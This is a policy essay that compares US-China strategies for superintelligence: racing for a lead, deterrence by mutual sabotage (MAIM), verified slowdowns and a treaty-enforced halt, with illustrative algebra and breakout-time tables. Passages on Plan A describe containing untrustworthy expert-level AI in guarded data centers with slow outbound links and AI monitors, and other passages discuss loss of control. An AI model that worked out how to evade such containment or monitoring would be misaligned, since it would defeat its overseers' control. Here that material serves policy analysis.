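Under Plan B, the United States tries to lengthen its lead by sabotaging Chinese AI development, with attacks that could escalate to physical strikes on data centers or chip factories. Each month of progress that China loses gives the United States another month to spend on safety, but the sabotage also raises the risk of war. Lifland describes Plan B as continuing development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while using various methods to slow China down.

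Plan D is to race at full speed without pausing. Under this plan, AI companies fully automate AI research by 2030 and reach superintelligence about a year later. The plan preserves the lead over China but leaves no extra time to make the AI safe.

Lifland would seek a deal before turning to Plan B because he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so even a well-protected lead would run out. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should turn to Plan B only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, since sabotage at the start would damage the trust that a deal needs.

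The ranking of the plans depends on how long safety work takes. If it takes a few months, Plan C could succeed without a deal or sabotage. If it takes ten years, Plan B would require holding back a major power for nearly all of that time, so a deal looks much better, even though one would be hard to get. The case for Plan B is strongest if the work takes somewhat longer than the existing lead and China won't negotiate.

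A larger lead helps only if someone can solve the safety problem before the lead runs out, and Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about whether that is possible. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, but that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be safe.

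### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the strategy's own assumptions to argue against it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from getting superintelligence first, by force if necessary. A race also makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety. If the leader succeeds anyway, whoever controls the AI may become too powerful for a liberal democracy to restrain.

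Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only for fear that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each country values mutual restraint at 10 points, racing alone at 7, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 12 points, it should race whatever it expected its rival to do.

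Supporters of a national lead can accept this and still argue that the United States shouldn't hold back, because it doesn't trust China enough. Inspections could address that objection by giving each side better evidence about the other. But a country can also misjudge the value of winning. If American leaders think they can control superintelligence and Chinese leaders don't, they will see the same situation as different dilemmas.

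*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also includes the size of the lead in its model, which is apparently the one The New Indian Express discusses. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader prefers to pause while the country behind sprints to catch up. The New Indian Express puts Amodei's plan in this outcome and says the outcome changes when the follower worries more about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. On that account, export controls can give the leader time but won't make China want to stop. Sharing evidence of danger with Chinese researchers might, although some of that evidence could also help them build better AI.

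A longer lead does less to reduce the risk of war than any other risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so such a war could also destroy the supply that the American lead depends on. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), American data centers also rely on Chinese-made components that could be open to surveillance or sabotage, and replacing those suppliers would take years.

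Supporters of the strategy have replies to most of the conditions that Barnett and Scher set for a national project. Parrack gives a good reply on keeping the lead, arguing for better security and more computing power. On alignment, Amodei replies that researchers can finally learn something useful by studying today's models, which is true but doesn't show that a year or two will be enough. The danger of abuse would remain even if the project met every other condition.

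Aschenbrenner's offer and Amodei's coalition are meant to avoid war by promising China a generous settlement. But nothing would force the United States to keep that promise once it could overpower China. Beijing would have to decide before then whether to believe it, and might prefer to act while it still could. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI that powerful.

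A more modest version of the strategy would avoid some of this danger. The United States could aim for enough of a lead to finish its safety work, without seeking military superiority. China would have less reason to attack, but also less reason to accept American terms. So the two governments would have to reach a settlement that both preferred to continuing the race, and China would need a way to check that the United States had slowed down.

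## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A country that is behind in the AI race can threaten to sabotage the leader's project instead of waiting for the leader's terms. If each major power can sabotage the others' projects, perhaps none of them will try to build superintelligence alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

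### Why a rival would attack

If the United States were close to building superintelligence, China would have reason to stop the project whether or not it expected American engineers to keep control of the AI. The United States could use an AI it controlled to dominate China, and an AI it lost control of could destroy both countries.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an "intelligence recursion", a project in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control.

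The paper arranges a rival's possible responses as an escalation ladder. The rival would begin by spying, and might then secretly sabotage the project's training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then physical strikes, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. At the top, the rival threatens things unrelated to AI.

The builder would struggle to defend against all of this. Burying a data center could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished.

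Threats of this kind don't work on terrorists, so deterrence is only one of three parts of the strategy. The second is nonproliferation, in which governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium and keep dangerous models from leaking. The third is competitiveness, in which they would build chip factories outside Taiwan, make more drones and admit more foreign AI scientists. Chip tracking also supports deterrence, because the threats have to work on everyone who could start a dangerous project, and a few governments are easier to deter than many unknown groups.

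Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as both a description and a recommendation. In their view it is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and states have strong reasons to do it. They deny advocating attacks, and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they also recommend that states maintain MAIM by agreeing not to fortify their data centers, building them far from cities, developing better cyberattacks against AI projects, making the escalation ladder clear to everyone, and using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones.

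Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the prediction that rivals will deter each other by threatening sabotage from the claim that we should want them to. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the world would be safer if it turned out false. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, hope the standoff will give way to a slow process of AI improving AI, under international supervision and with the benefits shared.

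### When a threat deters

For MAIM to restrain a builder, six things have to be true:

1. Rivals can see the project.
2. They can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.
3. They can disable it.
4. They can do so in time.
5. They will accept the risk of escalation.
6. The builder believes that they can and will do it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, draws a similar checklist from general deterrence theory. It adds that the builder must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line, the point at which rivals have threatened to respond. It also requires the threatened harm to outweigh the possible gain.

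Simple algebra shows what that last requirement involves. Let G be the builder's gain if it succeeds, C its loss if a rival stops it, R the value of holding back, and q the chance that a rival stops it. The builder continues if

(1 − q)G − qC > R.

The threat therefore deters only if q is at least (G − R) / (G + C). Suppose G is 100 and C and R are both 20. The rival needs a 67 percent chance of stopping the project. If the gain is 1,000, because the builder expects permanent security and world dominance, the rival needs a 96 percent chance.

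Abecassis sees a basic weakness in MAIM. The argument for MAIM depends on superintelligence being enormously valuable to its owner, but the more valuable it is, the harder it is to deter anyone from building it. Rivals can make up for this by threatening much more than the project. If the loss C is also 1,000, a 49 percent chance is enough to deter. But a loss of that size means something like a major war, and Abecassis considers threats of broad punishment much more likely to escalate than threats against the project alone.

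Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) give a harsher response to the strategy in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a builder loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by having its project sabotaged, since it loses the program either way. In the algebra, a stopped builder then ends up with R, the same as if it had held back. If that is right, the builder loses nothing by trying and will continue unless its rivals are certain to stop it.

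Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the builder would lose more than just the program. It would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, and if it ignored early warnings, its rivals would take this as proof of hostile intent and escalate. This fairly answers the claim that the builder loses nothing by trying, but it means the threat depends on the higher rungs of the escalation ladder, which are the dangerous ones.

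Deterrence depends as much on the value of restraint, R, as on the threat. A country is easier to deter if it believes that the others are holding back too. If the builder suspects that its rival is secretly racing, R might fall from 20 to zero, and the chance of stopping the project would then have to rise from 67 to 83 percent to deter the builder.

The rival has a decision of its own. Let p be the chance that the project would end in disaster for the rival if nobody interfered, L the size of that disaster, s the chance that an attack would stop the project, and E the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The rival attacks if

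s × p × L > E.

Suppose L is 100, E is 25 and an attack has a 60 percent chance of working. If the rival thinks disaster is 50 percent likely, it expects to gain 30 points from attacking and lose 25, so it attacks. If it thinks disaster is only 30 percent likely, the expected gain is 18 points, so it doesn't attack.

Deterrence can fail even when the rival would attack, if the attack isn't likely enough to succeed. In this example, a rival with a 60 percent chance of success would attack, but it would need a 67 percent chance to deter the builder. The builder would therefore go ahead and the rival would strike, even though both had foreseen the conflict.

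### Months to respond

The rival has to act in the window between when the project becomes recognizably dangerous and when the builder's AI can protect it from attack. Suppose the rival needs two months to detect the danger, one month to decide what to do and one month to do it. It would finish with eight months to spare if the window lasted 12 months, but a month too late if it lasted three.

A faster takeoff gives rivals less time for sabotage. Suppose rivals can first recognize the danger when the builder's AI takes over all the research, and that an AI able to block attacks is still 60 months away at today's pace of progress. If research then runs s times faster than today, rivals have 60/s months to act, so a four-month response comes in time only if research runs at most 15 times faster.

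The size of the lead affects whether the rival has a reason to attack. A rival only slightly behind can try to catch up, which is much less risky than sabotage. As Delaney notes, a Chinese government that trusts its labs to follow quickly may see no need to attack. The table's figures are illustrative. Each gap is the lead multiplied by the speed-up, measured in months of progress at today's pace, on the assumption that the rival gets no earlier help.

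| Speed-up | Window | Result of a four-month response | Gap from a six-month lead | Gap from a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30 months | 26 months to spare | 12 months | 2 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 8 months to spare | 30 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 2 months to spare | 60 months | 10 months |
| 20 times | 3 months | 1 month too late | 120 months | 20 months |

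Suppose a rival fears domination only if it expects to fall at least 24 months behind. If the leader is six months ahead, the rival has both a reason to attack and enough time to do so when the speed-up is between four and 15. If the leader is only one month ahead, the gap doesn't reach 24 months until the speed-up reaches 24, which leaves the rival too little time to attack. Fear of domination therefore supports MAIM best when the leader has a substantial lead and takeoff is neither very slow nor very fast.

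The fear that the leader will lose control of its AI doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. A rival that takes this danger seriously has reason to stop a project that is only a month ahead, but it would also have to stop its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would have enough time to notice and respond, because most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks the transition could be too fast for that. On Forethought's estimates of the speed-up, a response that takes four months would usually be fast enough, but only if the 60-month figure is about right, which nobody knows.

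A government might shorten its response from four months to three by preparing its attacks in advance. It could respond even faster by deciding beforehand what evidence would trigger an attack, but then it would have less chance to discover that the evidence was wrong.

States could also set the red line earlier. Abecassis proposes watching advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centers, so that deterrence prevents advanced AI development instead of interrupting it. If rivals responded to the construction of a large data center 18 months before a recursion could begin, a three-month window would become 21 months. This would mean giving up many of the benefits of advanced AI, since the same data center could serve ordinary customers. A red line that early amounts to a halt enforced by threats, and it would probably work better under an agreement with inspections.

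### Seeing the project and judging it correctly

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks rivals will often misjudge each other's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centers are easy to count but can be a misleading measure of progress, because new algorithms and better use of data also drive it. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed far less infrastructure than leading American labs.

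Arnold also points out that AI progress may come in sudden jumps and that development takes place at many labs, some with several sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who discovers how far a rival has progressed may also steal its research. A country that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress, perhaps by using AI to produce false information.

Rivals can attack a harmless project or fail to act against a dangerous one. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new method developed with few chips and do nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 20 large projects is dangerous, and that intelligence agencies flag a dangerous project 90 percent of the time but also flag 10 percent of the ordinary ones. They would raise on average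 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two thirds would be false. Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms when dangerous projects are rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging transparency. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But under a policy of preventive attack, governments already have a planned response when a false alarm comes, so MAIM makes anyone safer only if it greatly improves visibility.

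It is also unclear how the transparency would come about. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. States could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would look like blackmail. It would be less dangerous to start with what they can already see. Satellites can find large data centers, so a government could demand to inspect a large new one without knowing what it was for. This would not help with small or scattered projects.

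A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Whether this is true depends on what the rival can see. If the rival can see everything, and an attack is worthwhile and likely enough to succeed, there is an equilibrium in which the rival would attack any dangerous project, so the builder never starts one.

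That outcome is not stable when the evidence is unreliable. If the builder never cheated, every alarm would be false and the rival would have no reason to act on it, so the builder could cheat safely. If the builder always cheated, the rival would attack at every alarm, and the builder might do better to hold back. An equilibrium still exists if both sides can choose at random, but it is dangerous, because the builder sometimes cheats and the rival sometimes attacks a harmless project, possibly with missiles.

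Even if rivals could see everything about each other's AI projects, they would have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis answers that automation grows gradually, so a builder can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developers intend this, and it may improve further after training, so rivals would have to watch ordinary commercial development as well.

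Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a country that reached superintelligence might no longer be exposed to retaliation, as it would be after taking down the American power grid. A builder near the end of a recursion therefore has more reason than a hacker to test a vague threat.

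### Stopping a project or only delaying it

MAIM requires attackers to have the advantage over AI projects, but not over hospitals or in biology. If AI helped developers remove nearly all the flaws in their software, most defenders would be safer, but rivals would lose their least violent way to stop a dangerous project.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that attackers have this advantage now. The largest data centers are hard to build underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against all of this would take so much time and money that the builder might fall behind.

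Abecassis accepts that a rival could damage an AI project but doubts that it could stop one. Developers track a model closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, some of which could switch their machines off before the damage spread. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the two countries sabotage each other's projects and both keep advancing, but more slowly.

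The exercises are weak evidence, as Abecassis admits, because the players had to guess what attacks could do. The point about backups is stronger. To stop a project for long, an attacker would have to destroy its chips or power supply, or corrupt the model without anyone noticing. Delaney adds that if the United States suspected China of hiding malicious code in an American AI, it might not dare to use that AI for military purposes, even if the suspicion was wrong.

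Suppose each attack sets the project back three months, and the rival manages one every six months. The builder then advances at half speed. That could help anyone who wants more time for safety work, and the AI Futures Project's Plan B would use sabotage for this purpose. But the builder still eventually reaches superintelligence, so q in its inequality stays close to zero and the attacks don't deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is worthwhile even if a determined builder continues, because it slows the builder down and pushes it toward less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defense, but it supports a much weaker claim than that no state would dare to try to build superintelligence.

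If projects become hard to hack, rivals must either give up or use physical force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, warns that MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and be dangerously unstable. Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, doubts that even missiles would be enough, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rivals might need to hit far fewer targets as long as frontier training depends on a handful of enormous sites, but spreading training over many locations would make Mazarr's count more realistic.

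This is why fortifying a data center can look like preparation for a race, even if the owner only wants to protect it. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the problem to missile defense during the Cold War. The superpowers agreed to limit such defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 because each feared that the other might attack if it was shielded from retaliation.

### Keeping out thieves but not governments

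Barnett and Scher noted that threats of sabotage work only if security keeps out terrorists but lets in rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security against well-financed terrorist groups, not against the best efforts of the most capable states.

That recommendation conflicts with the strategy of holding a national lead, which depends on keeping China from stealing American models. An opening that lets a foreign agency damage a model may also let the agency copy it. Theft would shorten the American lead that China feared, which could lower the risk of domination. But it would also give another government a very dangerous AI, which could raise the risk of loss of control.

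As AI makes skilled hacking easier, criminal groups may also soon be able to do what only intelligence agencies can do today. Security that keeps out every criminal group might then keep out governments too. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing to give each other access openly, through inspections and perhaps shared off switches, while keeping everyone else out. MAIM would then depend less on poor security.

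### Whether a rival would go through with it

A government won't attack unless it believes that superintelligence is near and would change the balance of power. Delaney reports that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could watch American labs closely and still misjudge what they were about to achieve. He and Peter Wildeford raised similar doubts about foresight in Wildeford's earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They also doubted that a country only a few months ahead could gain a decisive advantage.

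Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They add that spies and military hackers routinely prepare for this sort of operation. That preparation makes threats of espionage and cyberattacks credible, but it is much weaker evidence that a state would launch a missile strike on American or Chinese soil, which a national leader would have to order.

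Rehman and colleagues also call sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for superintelligence is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defense, and they expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes. But how the country building the AI sees sabotage matters more here than which side is right. If Americans think of a data center as a private business, they will probably see an attack on it as an unprovoked act of war and demand retaliation.

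The two sides also disagree about what MAIM has in common with mutual assured destruction. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because each side could wait, knowing that it could still retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM depends on acting first, but don't think it helps to judge MAIM by nuclear standards. They see American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program as a closer parallel.

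Mazarr's argument is stronger, because under MAIM a rival that waits too long loses its ability to respond. The closer the builder seems to success, the more dangerous it is for the rival to wait for better evidence. Rehman and colleagues feared that this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The comparison with Iran is also imperfect, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

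Starting at the bottom of the escalation ladder gives both sides time to reconsider. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can also show where a rival's limits are when talks have failed to do so. They also say that MAIM works even when nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who is behind it. But it is hard for an attack to communicate limits and stay anonymous at the same time. If the builder blames a faulty chip for a failed training run, it has received no warning. To make the warning clear, the attacker has to reveal itself, which risks retaliation.

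Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, with the United States as the builder and China as the rival. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Because each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened, they can be multiplied, which gives only about a 25 percent chance of all three even though each step is fairly likely. The estimates are one analyst's judgments.

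### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr proposes replacing the threats with a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely, keep up in AI, and hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no one could hope to destroy it in a first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress.

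This advice on fortified data centers is the opposite of MAIM's, mainly because Mazarr expects a more gradual takeoff. He thinks superintelligence will develop through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to become usable weapons or products. No single advance would then let one country dominate the other, so a rival would gain little from a preventive attack. Protecting AI projects well would remove most of the remaining temptation to attack.

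If a recursion could instead produce superintelligence within a year, the same protection would let a country race without fear of interruption. Its rivals would know this and might attack before the defenses were complete. A promise not to attack would be hard to keep, since a government that kept it could lose everything. Mazarr concedes that his assessment would change if a single clear threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence, but by then the hardened sites he recommends would already exist.

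## Verified slowdowns and a global halt

If governments expect that neither a national lead nor threats of sabotage will give them enough time, they could agree to slow down together. Under a verified slowdown, they would keep developing AI at a limited pace, and inspections would let each party detect cheating. Under a halt, they would stop frontier development until someone could show that it was safe. The most detailed plan for a slowdown is Plan A of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI.

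Supporters of both proposals think that no single country can get far enough ahead to make superintelligence safe. An American pause would use up the lead over China in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, Scher and colleagues estimate that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Supporters also think that training dangerous AI takes so many specialized chips that inspectors can find them, and that the United States and China would both be safer if they held back together than if they raced.

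They disagree about how long an agreement can last and whether people can trust safety research that AI helps to do. If agreements tend to collapse after 10 or 15 years and AI can help to solve alignment, it makes sense to spend those years building better AI under supervision. But if AI-assisted safety research is likely to go wrong, building better AI just makes the danger arrive sooner.

### How Plan A would work

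In the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, calls this easy because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all within reach of one of the two governments. Auditors make sure the factories sell only to licensed customers. The two governments then find the existing chips, using manufacturers' sales records and the size and power use of large data centers. They move these chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", that the other side can inspect.

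The equipment for monitoring what those chips do isn't ready and, according to Astral Codex Ten, will probably take one to two years. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centers. In a summary of Plan A for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data center would cost 0.1 to 1 percent more. But monitoring known data centers doesn't reveal hidden ones. In the discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another version of the proposal, the author accepts that finding hidden sites is a very important problem that the system doesn't address.

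Frontier development would stop while the governments set all this up. From the early 2030s, AI companies would train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would hold the ceiling at about the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level would then work on alignment, and the governments would allow superintelligence around 2040 if that work had succeeded.

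Because Plan A doesn't assume that the expert-level systems are trustworthy, it would run them in guarded data centers with outgoing connections so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor these systems. A reply in the AI Futures Project's forum discussion says that the ceiling should be lower if such controls work only on weaker AI, and that the alignment stage should last longer if a few years aren't enough.

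Companies would also have to publish their research methods, though not their models. Because competitors could copy a better algorithm at once, a company would gain little from finding one, and companies would spend less on the search. The AI Futures Project wants progress to come mainly from adding chips because a government can destroy chips if the agreement fails but can't erase researchers' knowledge of an algorithm.

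The last part of the plan is mutually assured compute destruction, a version of MAIM that both sides accept in advance. Each country would put its data centers where the other could easily destroy them. Commenters give the example of American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A government that broke the agreement would expect to lose the chips it needed to benefit from breaking it.

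### Breakout time

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if China hides as many chips as it can. Astral Codex Ten, citing the scenario's supplement on covert projects, reports that the United States could locate 98.5 percent of China's chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to train a dangerous AI with them. The time a covert project needs to reach a dangerous capability is called its breakout time.

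In the forum discussion, the AI Futures Project gave the numbers behind this estimate. The covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The world has the equivalent of 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. If China had about a sixth of the world total, close to the 15 percent share that Segal reported for 2025, the covert project would have 1.5 percent of China's chips.

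In the scenario's race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would begin, but a covert project started at the pause does not reach it until about 2044. One reader was baffled by this gap, and the AI Futures Project answered that the covert project has far fewer chips.

A simple calculation shows how much this answer depends on algorithms. Suppose reaching superintelligence takes the work of 100 million chips for one year, using the methods known when the pause begins. At constant efficiency, 500,000 hidden chips would need 200 years. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, a project with *H* hidden chips finishes after *T* years, where

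*H* × (*g*^*T* − 1) / ln *g* = 100 million.

The table gives *T* in years. All its figures are illustrative.

| Share of China's chips hidden | Methods improve 25% a year | 50% a year | 100% a year | 200% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (500,000 chips) | 17 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 3% (1 million) | 14 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 6% (2 million) | 11 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 15% (5 million) | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The scenario's 14 years would correspond to methods becoming about a third more efficient each year. If inspectors missed twice as many chips, the breakout time would fall by three years or less. If methods doubled in efficiency every year instead of improving by 25 percent, the breakout time would fall by ten years. Slowing algorithmic progress therefore matters more than finding the last few chips. Publishing all research is risky because it gives companies less reason to look for better algorithms but gives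 the covert project every algorithm they do find.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Hidden chips wear out, and if a fifth of them failed each year without replacement, the 11 years in the first row would become about 20. But the hidden project's own AI could speed up its research, which would shorten the time. Spies might also find the project before it finishes, which the AI Futures Project thinks is very likely for a project of that size.

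A government that left the agreement openly would have a much shorter breakout time, because it could use all its declared chips. The scenario's companies are only about a year from superintelligence before the pause, and by the mid-2030s they would have better AI and many more chips. Inspection would reveal this kind of exit but couldn't stop it, so Plan A also needs the threat of destruction.

### What a halt would prohibit

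Under the MIRI draft, governments would ban any training run using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI, but developers couldn't repeat the training of many of today's models. Scher and colleagues note that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit.

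AI systems would keep getting more capable under a fixed limit on training compute, because training methods would improve. If methods doubled in efficiency every year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would, after ten years, match a run of about 10^27 FLOP with the original methods. Governments would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They would check compliance through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

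Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would find chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-use measurements and short-notice inspections. They would move the chips to monitored facilities and check whether people were using them to run old models or train new ones. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, members could disrupt a project that refused to stop, so a halt would not entirely remove the threat of sabotage.

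Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, and that inspections could leak secrets. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but could become less effective as AI advances. They expect the halt to last as long as safety requires, possibly for decades.

*AI 2040* calls its version of a halt Plan S. According to a passage that the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, governments in the best versions of Plan S would admit that the agreement will eventually end. They would first stop making frontier AI more capable and then take several years to plan a safe way forward. This might look much like the opening pause of Plan A, followed by a decision on whether to resume development.

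### Whether to build during the delay

Nate Soares of MIRI would prefer a halt. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people who work with AI on alignment will probably "converge on wrong answers". Soares thinks the honest answer would be to back away from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but that people would be more likely to push ahead than to accept it. He still praises *AI 2040* as the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He hopes an attempt at Plan A would produce enough evidence of danger to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

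The AI Futures Project's main objection to a halt is that it would be unstable. According to *Executive summary*, even a well-implemented Plan S could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within about a decade, while a well-implemented Plan A would probably work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

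The record of arms control gives some support to this worry. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. These cases suggest that a ten-year agreement is possible, but that nobody should count on one lasting 50 years.

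Whether Plan A or a halt is better depends on both how quickly agreements collapse and how much AI can help with alignment. Suppose Plan A needs ten years, a halt needs 30, and any earlier collapse counts as a failure. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting 30. If a halt that lasts 30 years has a 90 percent chance of ending with safe AI, Plan A is the better choice when AI-assisted alignment has at least a 32 percent chance of working. If the yearly chance of collapse is only 1 percent, that threshold rises to 74 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but Soares and the AI Futures Project could agree on almost everything else and still choose different plans because they estimate these chances differently.

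Governments could revive a halt that collapsed, so a collapse might not be a complete failure. One critic of Plan A thinks the world may also become friendlier during a long pause, as Europe has since 1926. In the critic's view, restarting AI would be much safer if the United States and China of 2126 got along as well as France and Germany do now. The AI Futures Project says Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

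### Chips that outlast the agreement

If chip production continues while governments limit AI capability, a compute overhang builds up, which is a stock of chips that developers could quickly put to work if the limits ended. Progress might then be faster than if there had never been an agreement. Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem, according to Mowshowitz. If the number of chips grew by 50 percent a year, there would be about 58 times as many at the end of a ten-year agreement as at the start.

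The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. This works best when one side suddenly breaks the agreement and the other responds in time. It works less well if both governments gradually lose interest or let the agreement expire, as happened with New START. Neither might want to attack first, so both would still have all their chips when the race resumed.

Several commenters would shrink the stock of chips instead. One proposes destroying much of it, along with the most advanced chip factories and their equipment, and thinks rebuilding all this and training frontier AI again would take ten to 20 years. If the agreement failed, governments would have that time to negotiate a new one. Another commenter cites China's long effort to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind for printing chips. Chinese engineers reportedly completed a prototype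 in 2025, and the government hopes for working chips by 2028.

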